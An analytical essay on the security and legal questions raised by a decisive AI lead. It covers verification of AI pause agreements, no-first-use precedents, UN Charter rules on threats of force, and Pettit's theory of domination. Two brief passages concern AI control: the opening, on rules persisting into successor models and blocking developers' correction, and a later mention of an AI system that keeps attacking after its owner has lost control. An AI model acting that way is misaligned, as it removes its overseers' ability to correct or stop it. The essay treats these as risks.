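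AI systems also help to build their successors. A guarantee that covered only the present model might last a few months, so the model would have to refuse to help build any successor that lacked the same guarantee. Nobody knows how to make a rule persist from one model to the next. A method that worked would be dangerous, because it could stop developers from correcting a system whose goals turn out to be wrong, and someone could use it to make bad principles permanent.

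Patell and Guest also consider restricting weapons. An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Its software would have to recognise an attack, even though the owner might fake one to unlock the weapon and an enemy might hide one to keep it locked. A missile that shuts itself off over a rival's territory has an easier task, since it only has to detect its own location. The rival would still need to check that the United States had no other missiles without the lock.

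### What inspectors could check

Most of these guarantees depend on verification methods that are still largely proposals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) focuses on three tasks: finding AI compute, checking that known compute is not being used for a large training run, and confirming that model test results are genuine. It uses limits on training compute instead of measuring danger directly, because the science of AI safety is still too undeveloped to support a better rule.

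Cryptography might ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy that Vaynman and Volpe describe, because a developer can sometimes use it to prove a statement about a model without disclosing the model. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note that earlier methods of this kind do not hide a model's architecture, or basic design, which developers often treat as highly sensitive. A company might therefore have to give up part of its lead to prove that it was following the rules.

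Delay creates another difficulty. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two AI powers to stop developing stronger systems, and applies the model to Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under Plan A, the United States and China would pause development in 2035 and resume in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited clusters.

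In Gan's example, one country is six months behind when both pause. If it started cheating immediately, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader rather than six, because about 81% of its progress initially comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and it has less left to learn as the gap closes. But because both countries keep acquiring chips during the pause, a follower that started cheating after two years could catch up in 5.7 months. Inspectors would then have to discover cheating much sooner, which costs more.

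The agreement remains worth its monitoring costs for 18.9 months. Halving those costs extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling them makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If both countries also commit to safety research that the other can verify, it lasts 25.5 months. All these periods are much shorter than the five years in Plan A.

Gan presents these figures as illustrations, and they depend on assumptions such as compute doubling every six months. An agreement that also limited purchases of new chips would presumably last longer. On the other hand, his measure of the burden of monitoring includes only resources, not the secrets that a country reveals to inspectors. The model is most useful for showing that an inspection system can be adequate when an agreement begins and become inadequate later, even if nobody has cheated.

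### Whether rivals believed nuclear promises

Several nuclear states have made no-first-use pledges, promising not to use nuclear weapons unless someone else uses them first. China made one immediately after its first nuclear test in 1964, and Chinese officers still insisted on it when the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, visited in 2005, according to NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear security. The Soviet Union made a similar pledge in 1982, and India included one, with exceptions, in its 2003 nuclear doctrine.

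In *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, Talmadge, Narang and Michelini (2024) studied whether adversaries believed these three countries' pledges. They concluded that adversaries believe such a pledge only if relations are already fairly good or the state's forces cannot strike first. Neither condition is common. If relations were hostile and the state had even a latent ability to strike first, its adversaries usually assumed that it might.

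NATO leaders doubted the Soviet pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and they had some reason to. Gural recounts in *Declaratory Policy and Nuclear Competition* that Soviet military leaders opposed the policy and worked to keep a first-strike doctrine. Russia abandoned the pledge in 1993. Even a government that makes such a pledge may not trust another's. *It's Time for a U.S. No First Use Nuclear Policy* notes that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, has sometimes been dismissive of China's pledge.

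China's recent nuclear build-up has made its no-first-use pledge harder to believe, because China can no longer point to a small arsenal as evidence of its sincerity. Pan Zhenqiang, a former Chinese general, had argued that China would need a much larger arsenal to abandon no first use. Mount (2024) observes that China's nuclear forces have expanded dramatically since 2020, which raises legitimate questions about whether it will keep the policy or change what it means. The expansion doesn't prove that the pledge is false, since a state may also want more weapons so that enough would survive an attack.

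States can support a pledge by de-alerting, which means making weapons slower to launch, for instance by storing warheads away from missiles. *India and the policy of no first use of nuclear weapons* warns that deploying missiles with their warheads attached creates the material means for first use. Separate storage gives a rival some warning only if it can see crews attaching the warheads. Gural writes that other states cannot verify China's measures of restraint and that the United States has continued to distrust China.

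De-alerting would be less useful for AI than for nuclear weapons. A company could keep a dangerous model's weights on a disconnected server while its chips ran other models, but loading the weights again might take only minutes, and a spy satellite could not see it happen.

The best precedent for successful reassurance is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated a whole class of missiles and accepted inspections. *Accepting Vulnerability in the making of the INF Treaty* argues that accepting inspections was itself an act of trust, because it made each side vulnerable to the other. It attributes the change on the Soviet side partly to Gorbachev's new view of American trustworthiness. If this is right, governments can't rely on inspections to create all the trust they lack. The treaty's success was also temporary,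 since Russia later violated it, as a former American official recalls in New Paradigms Forum's *The INF Treaty’s Two Ghosts*.

Kydd (2000) offers a more hopeful theory in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showing that costly signals can reassure if trustworthy states are willing to take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. Gorbachev's concessions fit this theory, because a Soviet leader planning an attack would have been less willing to weaken his position. A state on the verge of dominance may have no comparable concession to make except giving up some of its lead.

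Other states may also doubt a possessor's reassurances. *Quick on the Draw* (Kim 2022), a survey experiment with the American public, found that people took other states' aggressive acts as evidence of deep hostility but were sceptical of reassuring ones. If Chinese officials react the same way, one hostile American operation could undo the effect of several promises.

### Why uncertainty helps

Proving restraint is hardest when a rival is sure that it will be overtaken. In the game above, a rival that is certain the United States will gain a decisive advantage keeps the peace only if it puts the chance of exploitation at 10% or less. If the rival instead sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so, it can tolerate a 40% chance of exploitation, because 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1. A less credible American promise is then enough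 to keep the peace.

Yoder adds that reassurance also requires the rival to be uncertain about the leading state's goals. If the rival thinks their goals may be compatible, it can learn something from the leading state's behaviour, but if it already knows the leading state wants to destroy it, it has no reason to believe any promises.

A promise of restraint also needs to last only as long as the danger does. If the rival expects to catch up in three years, a 1% annual chance that American intentions turn hostile adds up to about 3%, well below the limit of 10%. Plans to share or spread AI capabilities could therefore make the promise more convincing by shortening the time it has to hold.

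Attempts at reassurance can reduce this helpful uncertainty. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for AI-derived weapons might lead rivals to expect such weapons. If the rules raised a rival's estimate of the chance of a decisive American advantage from 25% to 50%, the highest chance of exploitation it could tolerate would fall from 40% to 20%. To offset this, the rules would have to at least halve the rival's fear of exploitation.

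Reassurance can make a rival think a deliberate attack is less likely, perhaps enough to prevent a war, but it does much less to address the risks of theft or of AI systems acting on their own. A rival that believed a promise of restraint would still have good reasons to repair its software, spy on American laboratories and build its own AI.

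## What international law counts as a threat of force

A worried government can do all of these things without breaking the United Nations Charter's rules on force. Those rules matter if it wants to bomb the rival's data centres or accuse the rival of acting illegally just by having a powerful AI.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The Charter allows two exceptions. A state may defend itself or an ally "if an armed attack occurs" (Article 51), and the Security Council may authorise force (Article 42).

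The Charter also uses "threat" in another sense. Under Article 39, the Security Council can find that a situation is a "threat to the peace" and respond with sanctions or force. A state can be a threat to the peace without threatening force. *Resorting to the Use of Force in Nuclear Operations* (Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg, 2021) notes that the Council has already treated the spread of weapons of mass destruction as a threat to the peace. The Council could do the same with a dangerous AI capability that nobody had used. But the United States and China can both veto its decisions, so it is unlikely to act against either of them.

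### What a state has to threaten

Article 2(4) applies only if the threatened act would amount to force. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg judge whether it would by its scale and effects. Killing people or destroying property is clearly force, and economic pressure alone is not. For cases in between, they suggest that disabling a nuclear arsenal's control computers for a few seconds might not count as force, but that a longer shutdown probably would.

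A hacking model can therefore be the means of an unlawful threat. Hollis and van Benthem (2021) argue in *What Would Happen If States Started Looking at Cyber Operations* that states can invoke Article 2(4) against threats of force in cyberspace as well as uses of it. François Delerue adds that a state can break the rule without specifying which kind of force it is threatening. A government known to have such a model could do so by threatening a neighbour with "serious consequences", without mentioning computers.

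A general lead in AI fits the rule less well, because a country could use that lead to ruin a rival's exporters or outbid the rival for every scarce resource, and neither would count as force.

### The 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons

The main authority on threats is the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion that the UN General Assembly requested. Such opinions do not bind states, but lawyers give them great weight.

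In paragraph 47 of its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice considered states that signal they have weapons to use against an attacker. It held that a threat is unlawful if the force threatened would be unlawful. A state may not, for example, threaten force to obtain territory or to make another state follow a particular economic policy. It may declare that it will defend itself, provided that the defence would be legal. Both kinds of threat can be conditional, so a condition does not by itself make a threat lawful or unlawful.

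Some states argued before the International Court of Justice that having nuclear weapons is itself an unlawful threat. In paragraph 48 of its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court accepted that possession "may indeed justify an inference of preparedness to use them", and that deterrence requires a credible intention to use them. It held that this breaches Article 2(4) of the UN Charter only if the weapons are meant for aggression, or for a defence that would necessarily be excessive or unnecessary. The Court did not decide whether any existing arsenal met that description.

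The judges also did not settle whether using nuclear weapons could ever be legal. They split seven to seven, and the president cast the deciding vote. The resulting opinion was that use would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but that the judges could not definitely conclude whether it would be lawful in an extreme case where a state's survival was at stake.

Under this reasoning, possessing a dangerous AI model is less likely to count as an unlawful threat than possessing nuclear weapons. A nuclear warhead has almost no peaceful use, so owning one is fairly good evidence of readiness to fire it. Owning Mythos Preview is much weaker evidence of readiness to attack, because its owner can use it every day to repair software. A defensive threat would also be easier to justify. The judges stressed that nobody can contain the effects of a nuclear explosion in space or time, but a hacking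 model might disable a single radar network. A state that threatened to release a self-spreading program could not make this argument.

### No general limit on armaments

Ten years earlier, the International Court of Justice (1986) had decided a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States for mining its ports and arming rebels against its government. The United States argued that Nicaragua's military build-up was excessive and proved its aggressive intentions. The court declined to assess this argument, holding that international law has no rules limiting a state's armaments except those the state has accepted "by treaty or otherwise". It also rejected Nicaragua's claim that American military exercises near its borders were an unlawful threat.

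If no general rule limits tanks, it is hard to see how one could limit AI chips. But a build-up can still convey a threat. *Nuclear Threats Under International Law Part I* (Hood and Cormier, 2024) includes sudden increases in weapons or troops among the ways states can threaten each other without words, depending on the circumstances. A state breaks no rule by having 50,000 soldiers, but if it moves them all to a neighbour's border during a quarrel, the neighbour may reasonably take this as a threat.

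### Whether a standing deterrent is a threat

Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg hold that merely acquiring the means to use nuclear force is not a threat, because the state has communicated nothing. They also think a threat needs an identifiable target, so keeping an arsenal to deter attackers in general is not a threat either. But they don't think a threat has to include a demand, so "We will bomb you on Tuesday" is unlawful even if the victim can do nothing to prevent it.

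The *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reaches the same conclusion about hacking. Its experts, convened by a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia, considered a state that aggressively develops the means for massive cyberattacks on a neighbour while tensions are high. In their view, acquiring these means is not a threat, but the state would break the rule if its leader announced that it would use them against the neighbour. The manual has no legal force of its own, but this example is the closest any of these authorities comes to the AI question.

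Some states disagree and regard the mere possession of nuclear weapons as an implicit threat to use them at some unknown time, as Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg acknowledge. Judge Christopher Weeramantry, who dissented from the 1996 opinion, took a narrower position. He distinguished weapons stored in a warehouse from weapons that a state keeps ready to launch, with a command system prepared to give the order. In his view, deterrence involves a real intention to use the weapons and so goes well beyond possession.

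Burroughs (2024), in *The Inadmissibility of Nuclear Threats*, also bases his objection to deterrence on more than possession. He distinguishes acquiring the means of attack, which is only preparation, from making a specific and credible threat. But he argues that a published policy of answering a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons is focused and credible even in peacetime. He concludes that if specific threats are illegal, this suggests deterrence doctrines are illegal too.

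Another dissenter, Judge Stephen Schwebel, thought the 1996 opinion was too hostile to nuclear threats. Before the 1991 Gulf War, US Secretary of State James Baker warned Iraq of terrible consequences if it used chemical or biological weapons. Iraqi leaders apparently took this as a nuclear threat, and Iraq did not use the weapons. Schwebel found it hard to believe that such a warning was unlawful.

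A threat may meet the requirement of a target without naming one. Hood and Cormier report an argument that India's nuclear doctrine, though worded generally, is a specific threat because everyone knows that it concerns Pakistan. A promise by the United States to answer "any adversary" with its most advanced AI would just as obviously concern China. If context is enough to identify the target, a state can't avoid Article 2(4) just by leaving out the name.

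The narrower reading is better supported as a description of current law. States that have nuclear weapons, or rely on an ally's, do not accept that deterrence violates the Charter, and Hood and Cormier find too little agreement to conclude that general deterrence is illegal. These states have a stake in the answer, but even their critics mostly object to weapons kept ready under a declared policy. A company's hacking model, running on ordinary servers under no such policy, is closer to the weapons in Weeramantry's warehouse, even though its owner could turn it into a weapon within minutes.

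A threat also has to be credible, but lawyers require only that the state might carry it out, judging by what it can do and how committed it appears. Experts disagree about whether a threat counts if the state plainly lacks the means. With AI, outsiders often won't be able to tell whether a state has the means, so a government could break Article 2(4) by threatening an attack with a model that doesn't exist.

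### Weapons that states may not possess

When states have wanted to outlaw possession of a weapon, they have done so by treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, stockpile or keep germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. Under a similar test in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, a toxic chemical is not a weapon if its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and holds a type and amount that fit that purpose.

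These tests allow inspectors to infer intent from what they find. A few grams of nerve agent may be for testing gas masks, but 50 tonnes are not. Neither convention requires a threat, or a plan to attack a particular country, for possession to be illegal.

Nuclear weapons have no equally broad ban. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017 and in force since 2021, forbids its members to possess nuclear weapons and, in a separate clause, to use or threaten to use them. Hood and Cormier counted 69 members in 2024, none of them nuclear-armed. Regional treaties that forbid possession cover about 60% of the world's states.

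The separate clauses are some evidence that possessing a weapon and threatening to use it are legally different. If possession were already a threat under Article 2(4), states that wanted a ban would have had less reason to negotiate one. This isn't conclusive, because states often repeat an existing rule to strengthen it. The 2017 treaty, for instance, forbids threats that the Charter already forbids in most cases.

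No comparable treaty limits a state's compute or forbids it from possessing an AI model. The Biological Weapons Convention would apply if a state used a model to develop a weapon from a pathogen, since it bans developing such weapons by any method. But a model that could help design a pathogen is not itself a pathogen or toxin, so merely possessing it would probably not break the convention.

A treaty on AI could borrow the test of purpose, but "types and quantities" would be difficult to apply. Attackers and defenders each need one copy of a hacking model. The amount of compute running the model is little better as evidence of purpose, because repairing a country's software may take as much computing as attacking it. Inspectors would therefore face the conflict between checking and secrecy that Vaynman and Volpe describe.

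### Companies and their governments

Article 2(4) binds states. A company that threatens to black out a foreign city may be guilty of extortion or terrorism under national law, but the threat does not breach the Charter unless it is attributable to a state. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg give the example of a firm that maintains computers for a defence ministry. If the state tells one of the firm's employees to hack another country's missile controls, and a missile kills civilians, the attack is attributed to the state.

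Anthropic's conduct does not count as the conduct of the United States just because the company has its headquarters there. But if the National Security Agency used an Anthropic model to break into a foreign network, that would be an act of the United States, whatever the company wanted. In 2026 a company that had a dangerous model usually held it by itself, and the rule against threats of force does not cover that situation until the company's government takes part.

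The home government still has some responsibility. In a 1949 case about mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. A government that knew a company's AI agents were about to hack foreign hospitals could not avoid responsibility just because the company was private.

Companies and governments also differ in what they can promise. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can bind a country with a public declaration if the intention to be bound is clear. In 2023, France said it considered itself bound by its 1995 promise about using nuclear weapons against states without them. An American president could make a similar promise about AI on the country's behalf, but the head of OpenAI could not.

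### When a rival's capability permits force

A state may lawfully destroy another state's weapon if the owner is about to use it, even if owning the weapon is lawful. The traditional test of imminence comes from the case of the *Caroline*, a steamer that supplied Canadian rebels from the American side of the Niagara River. A British force crossed the border and destroyed it in 1837. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming" and left no other means and no time to deliberate.

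Lawyers disagree about how early a state may act in self-defence under Article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". On the strictest reading, a state has to wait until the other side has launched its missile. Others allow it to act when the launch is about to happen. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg favour a looser test, which lets a state strike if the attacker is clearly committed to an attack and this is the last opportunity to stop it. Some governments have claimed a right to act against more remote dangers, but Hood and Cormier report that too few states accept this for it to be settled law.

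Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg imagine that State A has announced that it will attack State B with nuclear missiles at a time of its choosing. B then sees A moving warheads from deep underground storage to a missile base. If B reasonably believes that this is its last chance to prevent the attack, it may strike the warheads on the way. In a second case, A merely has nuclear weapons and a published policy of using them after a devastating attack on itself, and B has no right to strike, even if relations are tense.

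An AI model doesn't have to travel to a missile base, so a rival could argue that its last opportunity to act comes before training finishes. But having a last opportunity meets only half the test, since the model's owner must also be committed to an attack. The declining state in the shipping example had a strong reason to fight early, but it would have had no legal right to do so, because its rival had not decided to attack anyone.

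Someone who fears a decisive AI lead might object that a state which waits for evidence of commitment will wait until it can no longer defend itself. The objection is serious, but without the requirement, two countries racing to build the same AI could each lawfully bomb the other at the same time. In the seventeenth century, Hugo Grotius had already rejected the idea that fear of a neighbour's growing power justifies war.

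Sabotage is harder to classify. Destroying chips or cooling equipment is probably a use of force, because it damages property. Tampering with training data to make a model turn out badly may not be, though it could still be an unlawful intervention in another state's affairs. A state that has suffered a legal wrong can take countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts short of force. But possessing a powerful model isn't a legal wrong, so a state can't justify sabotage as a countermeasure if its only complaint is that the model exists.

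States would also struggle to justify using force in response to an accident. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg point out that force is unlikely to be a necessary response to a harmful event that was clearly unintended. An AI system that keeps attacking after its owner has lost control of it would test this view, because force might be the only way to stop it.

### The strikes on Iran

On 13 June 2025, Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces, commanders and nuclear scientists. On 22 June, American aircraft and missiles hit three nuclear sites, including the underground enrichment plant at Fordow. Iran had no nuclear weapon, but it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, well beyond what power stations need. The day before Israel attacked, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency had found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations.

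Israel told the Security Council that it faced an existential and imminent threat and had acted at the last opportunity. Its supporters pointed to Iranian leaders' calls for Israel's destruction and argued that Israel could not be expected to wait until Iran had finished a bomb. The United States described its own strikes as collective self-defence on Israel's behalf, meant to destroy Iran's ability to enrich uranium and to stop it from obtaining and using a nuclear weapon.

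Critics such as the international lawyer Marko Milanovic answered that even the last-opportunity test requires evidence that Iran had decided to attack Israel with a nuclear weapon once it had one. Nobody had published such evidence, and in March American intelligence agencies had assessed that Iran was not building a bomb. Iranian and American negotiators were due to meet on 15 June, which made it harder to show that force was the only option left.

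Israel's other argument is that its strike was part of an existing war with Iran, so Israel did not need to show that an Iranian attack was imminent. Iran had fired missiles and drones at Israel in April and October 2024, and it armed groups that were fighting Israel. But the direct exchanges had stopped more than seven months before Israel struck. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg think that a reply delayed by even a few weeks is probably unlawful unless there are signs of further attacks. As for the groups Iran armed, the Nicaragua judgment treats supplying weapons to fighters as less than an armed attack.

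The critics have the stronger legal case, because the evidence concerned what Iran could soon do much more than what it had decided to do. But governments may no longer enforce this distinction between capability and intent. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor. In 2025, Russia and China condemned the attacks on Iran, but the G7 leaders affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. If powerful states keep accepting such strikes, the law may change and give the owner of a large AI data centre less protection.

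### Three AI cases

Suppose that two states, Arden and Belmar, dispute a strait, and Arden's intelligence service has secretly trained a model that can shut down Belmar's power grid for weeks. Arden has communicated nothing, so it has not broken Article 2(4), even if it has already chosen a date for an attack. Belmar could lawfully strike first if it discovered such a plan and had no other way to stop the attack, but not if its spies found only the model.

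Now suppose that Arden's president announces, without mentioning Belmar, that the model has taken down a full-scale replica of a power grid. On the better-supported reading, this is still not a threat of force. States that regard any nuclear arsenal as an implicit threat might disagree, although their view is harder to apply to a model that also repairs software. Belmar would have a much stronger case if the replica was a copy of its own grid and the president unveiled it while the two navies faced each other in the strait. It could then argue that Arden's conduct identified Belmar as the target and communicated the threat. Article 2(4) would not apply if a private company had made the announcement without any direction from Arden's government.

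Finally, suppose the president announces the model and adds that Belmar must leave the strait by Friday or lose its electricity. This is an unlawful threat, since a blackout lasting weeks would kill people and Arden has no right to use force to win the dispute. A threat to disable Belmar's naval ports if Belmar invaded would probably be lawful. A warning that Arden would cut off its AI services to Belmar's companies would not be a threat of force, although the cutoff might cost Belmar more than a short blackout would.

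Even the unlawful demand doesn't automatically entitle Belmar to bomb Arden's data centre. Belmar can take countermeasures short of force and complain to the Security Council, but it may use force only if Arden is really committed to the attack and nothing else will stop it. Because an attack with the model needs so little visible preparation, the president's demand may be Belmar's best evidence of that commitment, and so its strongest legal argument for striking before Friday.

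## Whether holding unused power over others is domination

If Arden trains its model in secret and never mentions it, Belmar has no complaint under Article 2(4). But Arden's president could black out Belmar whenever she liked, and its people might object to living at her mercy even if she never did. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether that objection is sound.

Grotius rejected fear of a neighbour's growing power as a ground for war, writing in *The Rights of War and Peace* (1625) that human life never offers complete safety. He held that a state could take such power into account only if it already had a just cause for war and was deciding whether the war would be prudent.

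Immanuel Kant took the other side in *The Science of Right*, which became part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). He held that a state can threaten others by arming, or just by becoming formidably more powerful through acquiring territory. He added that a stronger neighbour's condition may wrong a weaker country "prior to any action at all", and that in the state of nature, a condition without a common legal authority, the weaker country could rightly attack. Kant saw relations between states as such a condition, as Classics of Strategy's *Kant and the Birth of Modern Idealism* explains.

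Two years earlier, in *Perpetual Peace*, Kant had argued that a state which openly claimed a right to preventive war would only bring on the disaster it feared sooner, because the stronger neighbour would strike first. The later passage sounds as if it grants that right, but the two are consistent if the wrong lies in the lack of any law between the two countries. The lasting remedy is then to create such law, which bombing the neighbour does not do.

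### The kindly master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit has developed a similar idea into a theory of freedom called republicanism, after the Roman republic, not the American party. His standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him go where he likes and has never punished him. The slave is better off than one with a cruel master, but he can go where he likes only as long as his master stays kind. Pettit calls this condition domination.

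*Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019) defines freedom in a choice as the absence of anyone with an "uncontrolled ability to interfere voluntarily" in it. Interference includes physically stopping people, penalising or threatening them, and deceiving them about their options. Control has to protect the weaker party whatever the stronger one wants, so good intentions don't count as control. As a rough test, Pettit asks whether people can look each other in the eye without a reason for fear or deference.

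Not everyone accepts that power alone is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018) lists this among the main disputes about domination, since some theorists hold that a person dominates others only by exercising or abusing power. On Pettit's side of the dispute, the argument about AI runs as follows:

1. To be dominated is to be subject to someone's unchecked power to interfere in one's choices.
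2. Someone can have such a power without using it or intending to use it.
3. The holder of an overwhelming AI capability has such a power over everyone who lacks a defence against it.
4. So the holder dominates those people, even if it never uses the capability against them.

### Whether only the probability matters

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think that people are free to the extent that others don't prevent them from acting. They deny that an unused power in itself takes away freedom, because they think freedom depends on how probable interference is. Kramer imagines a giant who is strong and clever enough to rule his whole community but prefers to live alone in the hills. If the giant will almost certainly never come down and give orders, Kramer thinks the rest of the community is about as free as it would be without him.

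Carter and Kramer can also explain much of what is wrong with the kindly master. A slave who must flatter his master to be left alone can speak his mind or go to the market, but not both. He has lost a combination of actions, which we can see without a special theory of domination. Likewise, a minister whose country depended on a foreign AI company might be free to criticise the company or to keep its services, but not both.

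Two invented cases show how Pettit's view differs from Carter and Kramer's. In the first, a friendly company has an AI model whose attacks a hospital couldn't stop, and there is a 1% chance each year that the company turns hostile and uses it. In the second, a criminal gang is certain to attack the same hospital, but the hospital's defences stop 99% of the gang's attempts, so the hospital faces a 1% risk in both cases. If the damage would be equal, Carter and Kramer have little reason to distinguish the cases. Pettit would say that the company dominates the hospital and the gang doesn't, or does so far less, because the hospital's safety from the gang doesn't depend on what the gang wants.

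Lovett and Pettit reply that they do care about probability. They want a high probability of non-interference in each situation, including the unlikely one in which the powerful party turns hostile. In the example, that probability is zero against the company and 99% against the gang.

Someone deciding how much to spend on security should side with Carter and Kramer, because a 1% risk carries the same expected damage from either source. Their view is less satisfying as a full account of the hospital's possible complaints. Its director might accept that the company is very unlikely to attack and still object that the decision belongs entirely to the company. That objection seems reasonable, which matters more than whether we call the problem a loss of freedom or a loss of standing. Kramer's giant is also an unusually reassuring case, because he is one person with a settled character, unlike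 a company or a government.

### Whether everyone dominates everyone

Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that Pettit's theory counts too many people as dominated. He imagines a slave with three kind masters, any two of whom could control him together, though none could alone. Simpson thinks the slave is still dominated, since only the masters' goodwill protects him. But everyone, even a king or a general, lives among people who could overpower them by joining forces. If all such groups dominate, nobody has ever been free in Pettit's sense, and it would be pointless to single out an AI company for having unused power over others, since the customers of any café have it too.

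Pettit's theory relies on citizens to keep their government in check, if necessary by rising against it, and no citizen can do that alone. So he can't simply reply that a group has no power until it organises itself. Simpson argues that if the people lack the power to resist their government, the state dominates everyone, and if they have it, the people dominate everyone, because they could also use it against any individual.

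Lovett and Pettit answer with the example of a woman who jogs through a park each evening. Any two of her neighbours could overpower her, though none could alone. Even if two of them want to attack her, they can't do it unless each knows what the other wants and they have an obvious plan, such as a time and place to meet. In a decent society, asking a neighbour to join in a mugging is risky, so the two will probably never learn that they want the same thing. Lovett and Pettit call a group that meets these conditions a capable team, and they hold that only capable teams dominate.

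Their contrasting case is a Black customer entering a café full of white customers in the American South in the early twentieth century. Everyone there knows that if one white customer orders him out, the others will help enforce the order. The white customers dominate him even if nobody gives that order. Citizens can check their government in the same way, provided they know that others would back them if they protested an abuse.

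The reply works well for strangers in a park but less well for Simpson's three masters, who could easily cooperate. Lovett and Pettit concede that the slave may have good reason to fear them, but say he fears domination that has not yet begun. That distinction may not reassure the slave, but the reply does keep the charge of domination from applying to every group of people who might conceivably cooperate.

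Lovett and Pettit would treat an AI company as a single agent, because the people who run it already know each other, share purposes and have a way of giving orders. Requiring several signatures wouldn't change this. Simpson mentions three officials who can launch a nuclear strike only by turning their keys at the same moment. Together they have a power that none of them has alone. Requiring three executives to approve any offensive use of a model would reduce the risk from one reckless executive, but outsiders would still depend on what the three decided.

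A state that has chips but hasn't trained a dangerous model is more like the neighbours in the park. Pettit requires a capacity that is "more or less ready to be exercised", which resembles the readiness test for possession. Such a state may be close to dominating others with a hacking model, but it isn't yet.

### Who lacks a defence

Whether a capability is overwhelming depends on who faces it. A model that can break into old software gives its owner a lot of power over a clinic that hasn't updated its computers for ten years, but little over a bank that fixes flaws within hours. A nuclear-armed state might suffer badly from an attack and still be able to retaliate severely. One company can therefore dominate some people and not others with the same model.

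Domination also comes in degrees, because power over people can cover more or fewer of their choices. Someone who can shut down a town's electricity can interfere with its hospitals, shops and trains, but can't control whom its residents marry. How much protection people need is harder to say. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, thinks republican freedom may be possible, but finds its requirement of protection too vague to settle the question. If a hospital's defences would stop nine in ten attacks by a determined company, Pettit's test of whether people can look one another in the eye doesn't establish whether that is enough protection.

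Law is another defence. An American hospital can sue an American AI company, call the police and press Congress for new rules. A hospital in Kenya can do much less about the same company, and less still about the American government. American voters and courts have some control over their government, but foreigners mostly don't. So a government can hold a dangerous AI capability under good constitutional control at home and still dominate people abroad.

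AI could also weaken citizens' control over their own government. Lovett and Pettit rely on citizens' ability to resist a government that attacks democracy. Governments have so far needed many soldiers, officials and police officers, some of whom might refuse an unlawful order. A government that could give most of that work to AI systems would need fewer people's cooperation, so its citizens would have lost part of the check that Lovett and Pettit depend on, even if it never gave an unlawful order.

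### Whether a mugger dominates

Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, objects to counting every power to interfere as domination. She imagines a mugger with a gun in a park at dusk. If his ability to shoot is enough for domination, he dominates everyone he could shoot, including a sunbather who hasn't noticed him. If he dominates only the person he points the gun at, domination seems to mean the same thing as interference, and Pettit's theory loses what made it distinctive.

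Gädeke avoids the dilemma by making domination depend on social structures, meaning the laws, norms and practices that regularly give some people power over others. An ordinary mugger has an opportunity, which disappears when a police officer walks by. If he robs women in a society where police and courts don't take crimes against women seriously, he keeps his power when the officer arrives, and he dominates them. Many other people help maintain that power by tolerating it, even if they never rob anyone. Social structures also give a master power over a slave who may be stronger and cleverer, because the law will return the slave if he runs away.

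On this account, a criminal who steals a hacking model is dangerous but dominates nobody, as long as the authorities would stop him if they caught him. A company that openly keeps such a model does dominate others if its government protects it, its customers can't easily leave and no court will hear a foreigner's complaint. If defenders repaired their software, the company could lose its hacking advantage but keep most of its power over those customers.

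Gädeke's account fits slavery and marriage law better than it fits a sudden technological lead. If a company discovered a decisive weapon, its power might at first depend very little on social norms, yet people would still be at its mercy. But she also holds that domination is endemic in a state of nature because, without institutions, the forceful can impose their will. If relations between states are still partly a state of nature, as Kant thought, a state with an overwhelming AI lead could dominate others because nobody has built the institutions that would restrain it.

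### Whether anyone can dominate a state

The victims discussed so far have been people and hospitals. Lovett and Pettit allow that organised groups can also dominate or be dominated, and they treat a state as an agent. But a state cannot feel humiliated as a person can, so one may doubt that dominating a state wrongs anybody.

In *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010), Pettit argued that free citizens need a state that other states and large companies don't dominate. If a foreign government can overrule a country's parliament at will, the voters who elected the parliament no longer control what happens to them. He limited the full claim to states that effectively represent their people, because a dictator who complains that a powerful neighbour restricts his choices is mostly asking to keep dominating his subjects.

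Gädeke objected to that limit in an earlier article, *The Domination of States* (2016). Gädeke argued that a foreign power that dominates a dictatorship also dominates its population, because it gains a say over whether and how they can replace the regime. Their own government already denies them control, and foreign domination doesn't restore it.

Gädeke's answer is more convincing for an AI capability that could shut down a whole country, since the dictator's subjects would be left without electricity. Pettit's limit makes more sense for a narrow power. If a foreign agency could disable only the computers a secret police force uses to track dissidents, the dissidents would have little reason to complain on the regime's behalf. They might still ask who controls the agency and what else it could disable.

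### A friendly superintelligence

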